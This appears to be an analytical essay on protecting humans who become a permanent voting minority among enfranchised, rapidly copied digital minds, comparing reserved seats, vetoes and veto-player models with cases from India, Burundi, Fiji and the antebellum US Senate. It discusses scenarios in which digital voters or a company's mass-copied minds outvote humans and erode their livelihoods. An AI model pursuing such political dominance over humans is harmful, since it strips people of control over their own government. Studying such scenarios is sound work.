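# Reserved Seats, Vetoes and Concurrent Majorities as Protection for an Outnumbered Humanity

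## How could humans become a permanent minority, and what would protection mean?

A digital mind is a computer system that has, or that people treat as having, interests of its own. A conscious AI would count, and so would an emulation, which is a computer model of one person's brain detailed enough to think as that person does. Experts disagree about whether any digital mind exists today. If many come to exist and a democracy gives them the vote, its human citizens could become a permanent minority, meaning a group that loses most of the votes it cares about and cannot expect to join a majority later.

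Human societies have long had permanent minorities, usually ethnic, linguistic or religious. Constitutions contain several devices for protecting them, including reserved seats in parliament, vetoes, and requirements that a community consent before a law passes. Very little has been written about how such devices would serve humans among digital minds. The writers who raised the problem mostly describe it without examining solutions, so the evidence about particular devices comes almost entirely from human groups, and applying it to digital minds requires inference.

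### Copying and the vote

The rule of one person, one vote depends on people reproducing slowly. A political party cannot produce a million adult supporters between two elections, but it might if those supporters could be software. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that anyone with the hardware can copy a program quickly and exactly, and that a copied mind is mature from the start, whereas a human pregnancy takes nine months and produces a baby. A digital population could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in centuries. Starting from a single mind, a population that doubled every month would exceed eight billion in under three years, given enough hardware.

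*Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (Calo, 2015) turns this into a legal dilemma called the "Copy or Vote Paradox". An AI announces that it is self-aware, and nobody can refute it. It cites *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), in which the US Supreme Court called procreation "one of the basic civil rights of man", and claims the right to reproduce by copying itself, the only way it can. The copies then want to count for representation in Congress, and eventually to vote. Granting all of this to a being that can copy itself without limit would overwhelm the system of government, so the law has to deny it either the right to copy itself or the right to participate. In The Boston Globe's *robots need civil rights too* (2017), Calo asked whether each copy would get a vote if an AI could make ten million versions of itself every second. In 2015 he doubted that machines would approach human intelligence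 in the foreseeable future. AI progress has since overtaken that doubt, but people still disagree about machine consciousness.

In the story, the copies ask to count for representation before they ask to vote. The US Constitution allots seats in the House of Representatives by population, not by number of voters. If copies counted as persons, a state with many data centers would gain seats before any digital mind voted, and its human voters would gain influence relative to voters in other states.

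Shulman and Bostrom write that democratic principles would entitle an enormous supermajority of digital minds to political control, including control over transfer payments and the system of property rights. Their example of a universal basic income shows why that could matter to humans. Digital minds may live far more cheaply than humans. If both received equal payments from a limited budget, rapid copying of digital minds would push the payment below what a human needs to survive and towards what a digital mind needs. Digital voters, with their lower living costs, would have little self-interested reason to object.

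Bostrom and Shulman (2023) also argue, in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, that once it becomes possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of minds. Part of the danger comes from other humans. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) raises the possibility that a single company could gain political power by creating very large numbers of digital "persons" with the right to vote. Computer scientists use the term "Sybil attack" for one actor posing as many to overwhelm a system that counts participants. Even the online essay *personhood for digital minds is good*, which favors legal status for digital minds, concedes that nobody yet has the tools to deal with such attacks by copied minds.

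Still, a small group is not necessarily a permanent minority. Digital minds may vary widely, and Shulman and Bostrom expect some to differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's. Digital voters could split into rival parties, and a small human bloc might then hold the balance of power, as small parties sometimes do in coalition governments. Humans become a permanent minority only if most digital voters agree with one another and disagree with humans on the issues humans care about most. Copying makes such agreement more likely, because copies of one mind begin with the same goals. A shared interest in cheap energy and hardware would also make it more likely. But much of the case for special safeguards rests on the unproven assumption that digital voters would agree in this way.

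It is also unclear what to count as one voter. In *New in Draft: Strange Intelligence*, Schwitzgebel discusses "fission-fusion monsters", minds that can divide and merge, and observes that a framework of individual rights needs stable, countable persons. A mind that split into a thousand on the eve of an election and merged again the next morning could claim a thousand votes or one, and existing electoral law offers no way to choose.

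### How many digital minds, and how soon

Two recent works quantify this prospect, and they measure different things. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026), a report from the research organization Rethink Priorities, estimates the number of AI systems that show enough of five observable traits: stable goals, a consistent personality, an ability to act in an environment, a capacity to learn, and general intelligence. It does not consider whether these systems are conscious. It makes one estimate from their likely uses and another from the growth of computing power. These estimates suggest there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. But a 95% interval would span several orders of magnitude, and the two methods together allow anything from millions to tens of billions.

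Many of these minds would be unusual citizens. In the median case, the most numerous are virtual friends, personal secretaries and characters in computer games, and Shiller expects a virtual friend to be active for about six hours a week. The estimates count the roles that systems fill for their users, so one model on one cluster of chips could be counted as a hundred different friends, while an electoral registrar might count it as one voter or none. The estimates could also be too low. Shiller assumes that people will build digital minds to meet existing human needs, and finds that demand will limit their number more than computing power will. If each new mind came with a vote, people would have another reason to build more, which the estimates leave out.

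In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in February and March 2025. They used a stricter definition of a digital mind, a computer system capable of subjective experience. They asked how many years it would take, after the first digital mind, for all digital minds together to match the welfare capacity of a given number of humans. Welfare capacity is roughly how much good or harm can come to a being.

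| Number of humans matched | Median answer | Mean, without "never" answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | 12.9 years |
| 1 million | 2 years | 33.2 years |
| 1 billion | 5 years | 89.2 years |
| 1 trillion | 10 years | 497.6 years |

The means are much higher because a few respondents expected growth to take hundreds or even thousands of years. Respondents also had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. When asked separately, the median respondent gave only a 40% chance of any digital mind by that year. Caviola and Saad add that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

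Neither work estimates the number of voters. One vast mind might have the welfare capacity of a million people but only one vote under an equal franchise. The experts also expected public support for full civil rights to stay limited in the first decade, so the digital population could grow large long before it could vote. Shiller's billions include systems that no legislature may ever want to enfranchise. The figures do support the weaker claim that if digital minds come to exist and then receive votes on equal terms, humans could lose their majority on the day of that decision or within a few years of it.

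The size of the minority is harder to predict. Humans would make up 1% of a world electorate if the roughly six billion adults alive today were joined by almost 600 billion digital voters, well above Shiller's range for 2050. A single country could reach 1% much sooner. One with ten million human voters would reach it with 990 million digital ones, which is within Shiller's range, but the country would have to host a large share of the world's digital minds.

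### The present legal position

For humans to become a permanent minority, digital minds would have to exist, and a state would have to recognize them as persons, give them votes and leave copying them more or less unrestricted. None of these conditions holds today. No AI system can vote in the United States, where, as AI Frontiers explains, current law does not recognize AI systems as legal persons. There is no known case of an AI voter in any other country.

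By September 2026, AI Frontiers had counted twelve American states where legislators had introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI systems legal personhood, declare them non-conscious, or both. Idaho enacted the first in 2022, when its supporters worried more about rights for animals and the environment. North Dakota followed in 2023, Utah in 2024, and Tennessee later. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) adds that Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Members of both parties have proposed such bills. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports on one from a Democratic representative, Adrielle Camuel, that would also stop people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability. Ohio has a similar bill, but *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year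 ends* (Trau, 2026) reported in November that the state had no substantial AI regulation and would probably not pass any by the end of the year.

These laws change little for now, because AI systems have no rights to lose. According to AI Frontiers, their main effect is to stop judges from recognizing AI persons on their own initiative. In *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, Liebman (2026) reads the Idaho and Utah statutes as binding agencies and lawmakers as well as courts. The Regulatory Review describes every such law as closing the question permanently, which seems too strong, because a legislature can normally repeal an ordinary statute by the same kind of majority that passed it. A ban on AI personhood therefore lasts only as long as enough human voters and their representatives want it.

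Governments could avoid the problem altogether by withholding the vote from digital minds. AI Frontiers suggests a narrow ban on AI voting, while *personhood for digital minds is good* describes a corporate-style status that would let digital minds take part in markets but not in elections. Shulman and Bostrom also mention limiting copying, for example by quota, and requiring the creator of copies to share its own voting power with them.

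Constitutional safeguards matter if nobody took these steps or if the steps failed. Whether special protection for humans would be fair to digital minds is a separate and hard question.

### Four safeguards and an assembly of 100 seats

Reserved seats are a number or share of legislative seats that only members or voters of a named group can fill. A chamber with an absolute veto is a second house, here elected only by humans, whose rejection of a bill no other body can override. A concurrent majority rule requires a decision to win a majority within each named group as well as overall. A blocking minority on constitutional change is just enough votes to keep an amendment below the threshold it needs.

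The last of these depends on entrenchment, which means making a rule harder to change than ordinary law. A suspensive veto, unlike an absolute one, only delays a decision, which the majority can still pass later.

An invented country with ten million human voters and 990 million digital ones makes the comparison easier. Humans are 1% of the electorate, and emulated humans count as digital voters. The assembly has 100 seats, and an ordinary law needs 51 votes. Strict proportion would give humans one seat, but the constitution guarantees them 20. The exact figures matter little, except that 20 seats is generous for 1% of the voters and still far short of 51.

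Now suppose the digital parties propose a law to ration electricity, giving less to homes and more to data centers. When most people speak of protecting a minority, they mean that it could stop a law like this. A safeguard that doesn't give humans that power must offer them something else.

Humans can also be harmed without an assembly passing any law. Shulman and Bostrom describe how cheap digital labor could drive wages down towards the subsistence level of a machine, which might be too little for a human to live on. Humans would then need a new law, perhaps one providing an income payment. A power to preserve the status quo (the policy that stays in force unless someone makes a new decision) would not produce one. So the second test is whether humans can obtain a law they need.

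The third question is whether the safeguard can survive an attempt to repeal it. The majority it obstructs has the strongest motive to remove it, and in the example that majority holds 80 seats. Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise that would leave humans a small share of a vastly larger total wealth, but they consider such a bargain easier to describe than to keep. The safeguard's survival depends partly on the rule for amending the constitution and partly on whether the majority obeys that rule.

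Finally, the safeguard places burdens on everyone else. Twenty seats for 1% of the voters give each human vote about 25 times the weight of a digital one, and digital citizens could reasonably object to that even if the assembly never passed a bad law. Vetoes also risk deadlock, in which a needed decision is blocked because those who must consent to it do not agree. A constitution can reduce this risk by limiting a veto to a group's vital interests, but somebody then has to decide which matters are important enough to qualify. Delay may be another burden. Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human ones. At a thousand times human speed, a bill that waited one week for human legislators to read it would keep digital citizens waiting for about nineteen years of their own time.

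## What do guaranteed seats give a group that can always be outvoted?

If all 80 digital members of the invented assembly vote to ration electricity, the bill passes by 80 votes to 20. It would still pass by 51 to 49 if the constitution gave humans 49 seats. Under simple majority rule, a group with fewer than half the seats cannot block a bill that every other member supports, even if its seats are guaranteed.

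Guaranteed seats give humans some things that a single proportional seat would not. Twenty members can read bills before the vote, question ministers in public and warn human voters of what is coming. They can also divide the committees among themselves. Many legislatures rewrite bills in committee, so a human member might win an exemption for hospitals even while losing the vote on the bill. All of this depends on the digital parties being willing to listen, and perhaps to wait for slower human colleagues. The seats are most useful when a digital party needs extra votes.

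### When twenty votes matter

Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, asked how to predict the protection that a proposed voting system would give to minority interests. Their answer, the Shapley–Shubik power index, is calculated from every order in which the voting blocs could join a coalition in support of a bill. In each order, the pivotal bloc is the one whose votes bring the coalition's total to the number needed to pass the bill. A bloc's index is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal, so the indices of all the blocs add up to one.

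If the humans form one bloc of 20 and the digital members one bloc of 80, the blocs can join a coalition in only two orders. If the humans join first, their 20 votes fall short of the 51 needed, and the digital bloc supplies the rest. If the digital bloc joins first, its 80 votes are already enough. The digital bloc is pivotal in both orders, so the human index is 0.

If the digital members split into two parties, A and B, with 40 seats each, there are six orders.

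| Order of joining | Running total until the bill passes | Pivotal bloc |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, humans | 40, 80 | B |
| A, humans, B | 40, 60 | Humans |
| B, A, humans | 40, 80 | A |
| B, humans, A | 40, 60 | Humans |
| Humans, A, B | 20, 60 | A |
| Humans, B, A | 20, 60 | B |

Each bloc is pivotal in two orders out of six, so each has an index of one third. The humans have half as many seats as either party but the same power, because any two of the three blocs can pass a bill and none can pass one alone. Even a tiny bloc can have equal power. The online explainer *Voting power* also finds an index of one third for each bloc when the blocs have 49, 49 and 2 votes and 51 are needed.

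The same arithmetic gives the human index for other ways in which the 80 digital seats might divide.

| Division of the 80 digital seats | Index of the 20 human seats |
|---|---|
| One bloc of 80 | 0 |
| 51 and 29 | 0 |
| 50 and 30 | 1/6 |
| 40 and 40 | 1/3 |
| Four blocs of 20 | 1/5 |
| 80 members who vote independently | 20/81, or about 1/4 |

With 20 of the 100 seats, humans lose all influence once a single digital party holds 51 of the other 80, or about 64%. If humans had only the one seat that strict proportion would give them, the party would need 51 of the other 99, or about 52%. The 19 extra seats therefore raise the share of digital seats a party needs to ignore humans by about 12 percentage points, which is a real but modest gain for so large a departure from equal votes.

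The index assumes that blocs are equally likely to join a coalition in any order, as though each were as willing to ally with one partner as with another. That is doubtful on electricity, because both digital parties run on it. They might compete fiercely over taxes and still pass the rationing bill together, and the human third could not stop them. Humans would have to use their leverage on other votes, for instance by supporting party A's budget on condition that A drops the rationing bill. Such a bargain could also win them a law they need, such as an income payment, but it would last only as long as A needed their votes.

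Whether digital voters would divide is therefore critical, and there is no direct evidence about it. Even copies with the same goals may disagree. If each copy wants hardware for itself, the copies are rivals, and those on northern servers may vote against those on southern ones over where to build power stations. If they all want the same outcome, such as the victory of a cause, they have little to dispute except tactics. Copies would also become less alike as they did different work and learned different things.

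Competition for the gains of office might divide the digital members. A coalition of 51 shares those gains among fewer members than a coalition of 80, so 51 digital members could profit by leaving out the other 29. The 29 and the 20 humans would then have 49 votes and would need to win over only two more members for a majority.

All this assumes that nobody designed the voters to vote as a bloc. A company that copied a mind to win elections would choose one that stayed loyal, and reserved seats would then be least useful in the time of greatest danger to humans.

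### What India's reserved seats have changed

No country has reserved seats for humans among digital minds, but India has for decades reserved seats for minorities in legislatures that pass ordinary laws by simple majority. These minorities are the Scheduled Castes, whom other Hindus once treated as "untouchable", and the Scheduled Tribes, who are indigenous communities. Ideas for India's *Caste quotas in politics and development outcomes* explains that the drafters of the constitution expected both groups to struggle in elections where only the leading candidate in each constituency wins. The drafters gave them seats in the lower house of parliament and the state assemblies in proportion to their population, about 16% and 7%. After long debate, they gave no such seats to women or religious minorities.

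Like the humans in the example, the two groups together hold close to 20% of the seats and have no veto. Whether the seats help them depends partly on whether it matters who a legislator is. *Minority representation and policy choices* sets out a theory in which it does. Candidates cannot bind themselves to their promises, and once in office they partly follow their own preferences, so voters cannot choose a policy and ignore who will carry it out. Parties may also have economic reasons never to nominate anyone from a minority. A law that forces them to nominate minority candidates should then change policy, even though the minority remains outnumbered.

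In *Can Mandated Political Representation Increase Policy Influence for Disadvantaged Minorities?*, Pande (2003) followed Indian states over time as the share of reserved seats in each one changed. More reserved seats for a group led the state to direct more benefits to it. Seats for the Scheduled Tribes raised spending on tribal welfare programs, while seats for the Scheduled Castes increased the number of state jobs set aside for minorities. Both groups obtained policies they wanted without having the votes to pass a law alone.

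Other studies found much smaller effects. In *Development from representation?*, Jensenius compared more than 3,100 state assembly constituencies in 15 states, matching reserved seats with unreserved ones that had been similar in 1971. By 2001, after thirty years of quotas, the two groups showed no detectable difference in overall development or in redistribution to the Scheduled Castes. Politicians and civil servants whom Jensenius interviewed in 2010 and 2011 pointed to the power of political parties and the incentives the electoral system gives members in reserved seats.

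India also reserves the presidencies of some village councils for members of Scheduled Castes. According to *Why political reservations*, the president is the only council member with a full-time post, and the council decides who is eligible for many public benefits. *Ethnic Quotas and Political Mobilization* (Dunning and Nilekani, 2013) compared similar councils with and without reserved presidencies in Karnataka, Rajasthan and Bihar, and found that the quotas had little or no effect on who received benefits. The paper's explanation is that parties in these villages draw members from several castes, and presidents reward their party. According to *Do Party Politics Undermine Ethnic Quotas?*, a summary by EGAP, a network of political scientists, belonging to the president's party may raise a villager's chance of a job or benefit by up to 30%. EGAP adds that the study covered one election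 cycle and could not measure the quotas' wider social or political effects.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Pande measured statewide policies, which the assembly makes collectively and a single legislator has little control over. If more Scheduled Caste legislators lead a state to set aside more jobs, people in unreserved constituencies can apply for them too, so a comparison between reserved and unreserved constituencies will show no difference. The village studies concern a post whose holder distributes benefits directly but answers to a party. Together, the findings suggest that reserved seats can influence decisions an assembly makes as a body, and that party loyalty can cancel their effect when an officeholder acts alone.

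*From Reservation to Transformation* (Ahmed, 2025) reports local effects of a kind that Jensenius did not find. It uses the 2008 redrawing of constituencies, which changed which places had reserved seats, as a natural experiment. In villages that gained reserved seats, more Scheduled Caste children enrolled in school, particularly in prestigious schools, and Scheduled Caste businesses grew in number and size. The two studies cover different outcomes and periods, and it is unclear from them which difference explains the contrast.

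India is an encouraging case for a permanent minority, but its large parties compete for Scheduled Caste and Scheduled Tribe votes, which make up nearly a quarter of the electorate. In the example, humans cast only 1% of the votes, and a digital party would court them only in a very close race.

### Who elects the holders of reserved seats

A reserved seat guarantees that its holder belongs to the group, but the rules for who elects the holder vary. With separate electorates, only members of the group vote for its seats. With a joint electorate, everyone in the constituency votes, but only members of the group can be candidates. India now uses joint electorates as the result of a famous dispute.

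In August 1932 the British government, which then ruled India, announced separate electorates for the "Depressed Classes", the official name for the castes that others shunned as untouchable. Only voters from these castes would choose the members for 71 seats in the provincial legislatures. B. R. Ambedkar, their most prominent leader, had argued for separate electorates. Mohandas Gandhi believed that they would divide Hindu society permanently, and on September 20 he began a fast to the death in a prison near Poona. Ambedkar gave way four days later. The agreement, known as the Poona Pact, raised the number of reserved seats to 148 but let the general electorate fill them, so the Depressed Classes lost the exclusive right to choose their representatives.

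The Pact left them a partial say. In each reserved constituency, Depressed Class voters alone would first choose a panel of four candidates, and the general electorate would then pick one of the four. The first stage was to lapse after ten years, and the constitution of 1950 kept the joint electorate without it. In most constituencies reserved for them, the Scheduled Castes are a minority of the voters, so a candidate normally needs support from other castes to win. This helps to explain the electoral incentives that Jensenius describes, because a member who pressed only the claims of the Scheduled Castes could lose the seat to another Scheduled Caste candidate who was more acceptable to other voters.

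In the example, a joint electorate would defeat the purpose of the reserved seats. An average constituency would have ten million voters, only 100,000 of them human. Candidates for the 20 reserved seats would have to be human, but digital voters would decide which of them won. The digital parties could elect 20 humans who favored rationing electricity, and the bill would pass by 100 votes to none. Humans would be worse off than with no seats, because the vote would make it look as if they had consented.

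A first round in which only humans vote, modelled on the Poona Pact, would help only a little. Under the Pact, each Depressed Class voter cast one vote to choose a panel of four candidates, so any candidate with more than a fifth of the votes was certain of a place. A digital party could get a friendly candidate onto the panel by persuading just over a fifth of the human voters in a constituency, and digital voters could then elect that candidate in the final round.

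Human seats would therefore need a separate electorate. Gandhi's objection touches on a drawback of this. When each group votes only for its own members, no candidate needs support from the other side, and parties have less reason to put forward people whom both groups can accept. Campaigns that set humans against digital minds might also unite digital voters who would otherwise split, and a united digital bloc reduces the human index to zero. This risk is greater if digital voters already see humans as a privileged group. But human voters are so few that a joint electorate would do little to prevent such a bloc, so the case for a separate one is still stronger.

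### How a ruling party captured Burundi's quotas

Burundi shows how a dominant party can take over a minority's seats while fully complying with the quotas. About 85% of its people are Hutu, 14% are Tutsi and 1% are Twa. After independence, a mainly Tutsi party monopolized power. In 1993 voters elected the first Hutu president, Melchior Ndadaye. Tutsi officers assassinated him within months, and civil war followed. The Arusha Agreement of 2000 and the constitution of 2005 attempted a compromise. *The review of constitutionalized ethnic quotas in Burundi*, by Raffoul and Ndayiragije, sums it up as security for the minority and democracy for the majority. Apart from three seats in each chamber for the Twa, the constitution gave Tutsi 40% of the seats in the National Assembly and half of those in the Senate. It also required half of the army and police to be Tutsi. Laws needed a two-thirds majority,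 so Tutsi deputies could at first block them.

Vandeginste and Raffoul (2023) report in *Mission Accomplished?* that the Tutsi parties asked for separate electorates at Arusha, fearing that "unrepresentative Tutsis" would otherwise take the seats. The Hutu parties refused, and so did the mediators, who thought they would deepen the ethnic divide. The negotiators instead required every party to present a mixed list, with no more than two candidates of the same ethnic group in any three consecutive places. If an election still produced the wrong proportions, the electoral commission would appoint extra members to correct them.

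The mediators were right in one respect. Burundi has had no large-scale violence between Hutu and Tutsi since 2005, and open appeals to ethnicity have largely disappeared from election campaigns. Raffoul and Ndayiragije note that even bills on land restitution, which had obvious ethnic stakes, did not split parliament along ethnic lines. This could be a sign of reconciliation, or it could mean that Tutsi members were no longer free to dissent.

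Good evidence supports the less hopeful reading. The CNDD-FDD, a former Hutu rebel movement, has governed Burundi since 2005. According to Vandeginste and Raffoul, it divided and co-opted the main party that Tutsi voters supported, banned another, and filled Tutsi seats with Tutsi from its own ranks. After the 2020 election, 39 of its 86 deputies were Tutsi. A 2008 Constitutional Court ruling and a 2009 electoral code allowed the party to remove any deputy who disobeyed it. Under the 2024 electoral code, quoted in *La consolidation de l'autoritarisme à l'épreuve de la fragilité macroéconomique persistante* (Nzopfabarushe and Ntakirutimana, 2026), deputies still lose their seats if their party expels them and their appeals fail. Meanwhile, an informal circle of generals, all Hutu and subject to no quota, came to make the real decisions.

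By 2025 the ruling party, the CNDD-FDD, had captured the Assembly. Nzopfabarushe and Ntakirutimana report that of 25 parties and coalitions that submitted candidates, only two had their lists accepted without reservation. International IDEA's *Burundi* (2025) records that the CNDD-FDD won 96.5% of the vote and all 100 elected seats, while the main opposition party was barred and observers reported ballot stuffing and forced voting. The commission then appointed eleven more members to meet the quotas. According to Benin Web TV's *In Burundi, the ruling party wins 100% of the seats*, three were Twa and the other eight came from the ruling party.

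The July 2025 Senate election is an even clearer example, because each province elects one Hutu and one Tutsi senator, and local councillors of every ethnic group vote for both. The Burundian newspaper Le Renouveau (2025) reports that the ruling party won 99.72% of the vote for the Hutu seats and 99.62% for the Tutsi seats. The head of the electoral commission announced that the ethnic balance had been respected, and each group did receive its allotted seats.

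Burundi's rulers also used repression, and no method of filling seats would have protected Tutsi parties against a government willing to ban them. Still, the joint lists and the rule on expulsion made the seats much easier to capture. For human seats among digital minds, the case suggests that only human voters should choose the members and that no party should be able to remove a member between elections. Even with these rules, a digital party could still finance human candidates or persuade human voters, and its persuasion could be hard to resist if digital minds were better at it than any human campaigner.

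Burundi's quotas were still in the constitution in November 2025, when the government defended its record before a United Nations committee on racial discrimination. A committee member cited reports that 90% of the security forces were Hutu, while the foreign minister said they were half Hutu and half Tutsi (UN Geneva, *Experts of the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination Commend Burundi*, 2025). The census does not record ethnicity, so outsiders cannot easily check either figure.

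The 2018 constitution removed the two-thirds requirement for ordinary laws, and with it the Tutsi deputies' power to block them. The quotas may not last either. The constitution gave the Senate five years to assess whether they should continue. The Senate began its assessment in July 2023 and has made no known decision to end or extend them. Ending them would require a constitutional amendment. Raffoul and Ndayiragije think the ruling party's Tutsi deputies would be unlikely to oppose one, because votes in parliament are not secret and expulsion from the party would cost them their seats.

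## What can a human chamber with an absolute veto stop, and what can it not?

Burundi's Tutsi deputies could block a law only while laws needed two thirds of the votes. A separate chamber can give a minority a veto that does not depend on its share of the assembly. Suppose the invented country adds a human chamber with an absolute veto over every bill. The assembly can still vote 80 to 20 to ration electricity, but if the human chamber rejects the bill, the old rules stay in force. The result would be the same if digital parties held all 100 assembly seats, or if copying had reduced humans to one voter in a million.

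The rule would have to require the chamber's approval for a bill to become law, not merely let the chamber object before a deadline. Legislators who think a thousand times faster than humans could send over more bills in a week than human members could read in a year. If unread bills became law at the deadline, the veto would offer little protection. Requiring approval would protect humans from unread bills, but digital citizens would have to wait for human members to read even bills that have nothing to do with humans.

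### Delay, refusal and the list of subjects

Fiji's 1970 constitution gave the Senate both a suspensive and an absolute veto. According to the text in PacLII's *Constitutional Documents*, the lower house could override the Senate on an ordinary bill by passing it again in the next session, at least six months after the first vote. The Senate could delay a tax bill for 21 days, an urgent bill for seven, and a bill authorizing government spending only until the end of the next day. The lower house could not override the Senate on a short list of laws, mostly about indigenous land.

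A suspensive veto would only delay the electricity law, giving humans six months to buy generators and campaign against it. The delay might also give them some leverage, because six months is a very long wait for fast digital minds, and the majority might soften the bill to avoid it. But the majority might instead shorten the wait by declaring the bill urgent, as Fiji's seven-day rule allowed for bills that the prime minister considered urgent.

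An absolute veto can cover every bill or only listed subjects. A list leaves the digital majority free to govern its own affairs, but a law can harm humans without touching anything on the list. If the list covered electricity for homes, the assembly could still give data centers the first right to buy fuel, and homes might lose power anyway. Broader wording would cover the fuel law along with many harmless ones. If the official who decided whether the veto applied in doubtful cases answered to the digital majority, that majority would in effect decide when humans had a veto.

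### How much power the veto gives

Against a united digital bloc, 20 seats without a veto gave humans a Shapley–Shubik index of 0. A veto over every bill raises the index to 1/2, if human members of both houses act together. A bill then needs both humans and the digital bloc, so whichever joins second is pivotal, and each is second in one of the two possible orders.

Suppose the digital members split into parties A and B with 40 seats each. A bill needs 51 votes in the assembly and the consent of the human chamber. If humans join last, A and B already have 80 votes but lack that consent. If humans join second, they raise the total from 40 to 60 and supply the consent. Humans are therefore pivotal in four of the six orders. A digital party is pivotal only when humans join first and it joins second, so the human index is 2/3 and each digital party's is 1/6.

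Half of that human power comes from the 20 reserved seats. If the assembly consisted only of the 80 digital members and needed 41 votes to pass a bill, every bill would need the support of A, B and the human chamber, so each would have a power index of 1/3. Having a human chamber is therefore a poor reason to give up the human seats in the assembly.

The index measures how often a bloc completes a coalition. It leaves out what happens to each side when no coalition forms, so an index of 1/2 does not mean that humans would get half of what they want.

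### Why a veto protects the status quo

A human chamber with an absolute veto would be what the political scientist George Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, calls a veto player, meaning a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. In general, the more veto players there are and the further apart their wishes, the fewer changes they will all accept.

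In a simple example, electricity policy lies on a line from 0, where homes have first claim on all power, to 100, where data centers do. The human chamber's favorite policy is at 20, and the assembly's, treating the assembly as a digital chamber, is at 80. Each chamber prefers whichever of two policies is closer to its favorite.

If the present policy is at 50, the human chamber rejects any move up the line because it takes policy further from 20, and the digital chamber rejects any move down because it takes policy further from 80. The same is true of every policy between 20 and 80. If the present policy is outside that range, the chambers can agree on a change, and the outcome depends on which one proposes it. The table assumes that one chamber makes a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal and that the other accepts if it would be no worse off.

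| Policy if nothing passes | Policies both would accept | Result if the digital chamber proposes | Result if the human chamber proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 to 30 | 30 | 20 |
| 50 | Only 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 70 | Only 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 90 | 70 to 90 | 80 | 70 |
| 100 | 60 to 100 | 80 | 60 |

Starting from 100, humans end up at 60 if they make the offer and at 80 if they can only accept or reject one. Fiji's Senate could not introduce bills. A human chamber with the same limit would always have to respond to the digital chamber's proposals.

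A split among digital members would help humans here too. Suppose party A prefers 60 and party B prefers 90. If the present policy is at 70, A's 40 members and the 20 human members have enough votes to lower it to 60, and the human chamber will consent. The range in which policy cannot change shrinks to between 20 and 60.

These positions are invented, and real ones are hard to establish even among humans. Ganghof (2003), reviewing research on veto players, separates studies that measure what the players want from studies that assume it. For digital voters there is nothing yet to measure. But the general result needs only the weak assumption that the two sides want to move policy in opposite directions.

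### When a law changes without a vote

Policy drift is a change in what a law does while its wording stays the same. Suppose the policy at 50 is a fixed monthly sum for every household to spend on electricity. Data centers bid up the price, the sum buys less, and the law now has the effect of a policy at 70. Nobody introduced a bill, so the human chamber had nothing to veto. When humans propose a larger payment to get back to 50, the digital chamber vetoes it, because 70 is closer to its favorite.

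Drift can also favor humans. If power became cheap, the same sum would buy more, and the human chamber could block any attempt to cut it. But the fall in wages that Shulman and Bostrom describe would work against humans. An economy of very fast minds could change more between two human elections than a human economy does in decades. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* describes the prevailing view in comparative politics that countries with more veto players can commit to a policy more firmly but adapt it less well. Humans in the example would need a policy that is both firm and adaptable.

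A veto over legislation cannot stop other harms that need no bill. Ministers who answer to the digital majority might stop enforcing a law that protects humans, for example, or digital companies might buy most of the farmland.

Some drift can be predicted and provided for in advance. Indexing a payment to prices, for example, lets it rise without a new vote. The index should follow the prices of things that humans buy, because if digital minds do most of a country's spending, cheaper chips could pull the general price level down while food and rent went up.

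Automatic renewal keeps a law in force until both chambers repeal it. If the household payment expired every five years, the digital chamber could end it by doing nothing. Permissions that digital minds need, such as licenses for data centers to draw power, could instead lapse unless the human chamber renewed them. Humans would then always have something to bargain with, but digital citizens could fairly call the recurring threat to their power supply oppressive.

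A default budget sets what the government spends if the chambers don't agree on a new one. If all payments stopped, humans who lived on them would be near 100 on the line, so the digital chamber could offer 80 and expect them to accept. If last year's budget continued, adjusted for prices, humans could reject that offer and policy would stay at 50. The default can therefore matter as much as the veto. Humans would need to secure all these provisions at the founding, because a digital majority already gaining from drift would have little reason to grant them.

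To get a remedy for a harm that nobody foresaw, humans would have to trade their consent to other bills. The digital parties might want a law to license a new type of reactor, and the human chamber could withhold consent until the assembly raised the household payment. Putting both measures in one bill would stop either side from taking its half and reneging. The tactic works best with a veto over every bill, because a chamber limited to listed subjects may have no power to block anything the other side wants. It also requires a majority that needs new laws, since a digital majority content with the status quo can let a human demand wait indefinitely. And holding up unrelated business will look like extortion to everyone else, which raises the risk of deadlock and gives the majority a reason to abolish the chamber.

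### Free states, slave states and the US Senate

Before the Civil War, the slave states of the American South used the Senate to protect slavery from a more populous North. Population determines how many House seats each state gets, and the faster-growing North held most of them by 1820, according to the North Carolina history site NC Anchor. But every state has two senators, and the South still had half the states.

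By 1796 there were eight free states and eight slave states, and Congress then admitted new ones in pairs, one free and one slave. Weingast (2002), in *Institutions and Political Commitment*, an unfinished book manuscript, calls this informal practice the "balance rule". It had no basis in the text of the Constitution. In 1819 the House voted to restrict slavery in Missouri and the Senate refused. The compromise of 1820 admitted Missouri with slavery and Maine without it.

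Equal numbers in the Senate gave the South an imperfect veto, since a bill could pass if a single Southern senator changed sides or the vice president broke a tie. Weingast argues that the balance was still strong enough to make attacks on slavery futile, so most Northerners did not think them worth attempting. If he is right, much of the veto's effect came from deterring such attacks, and a count of rejected bills would understate it.

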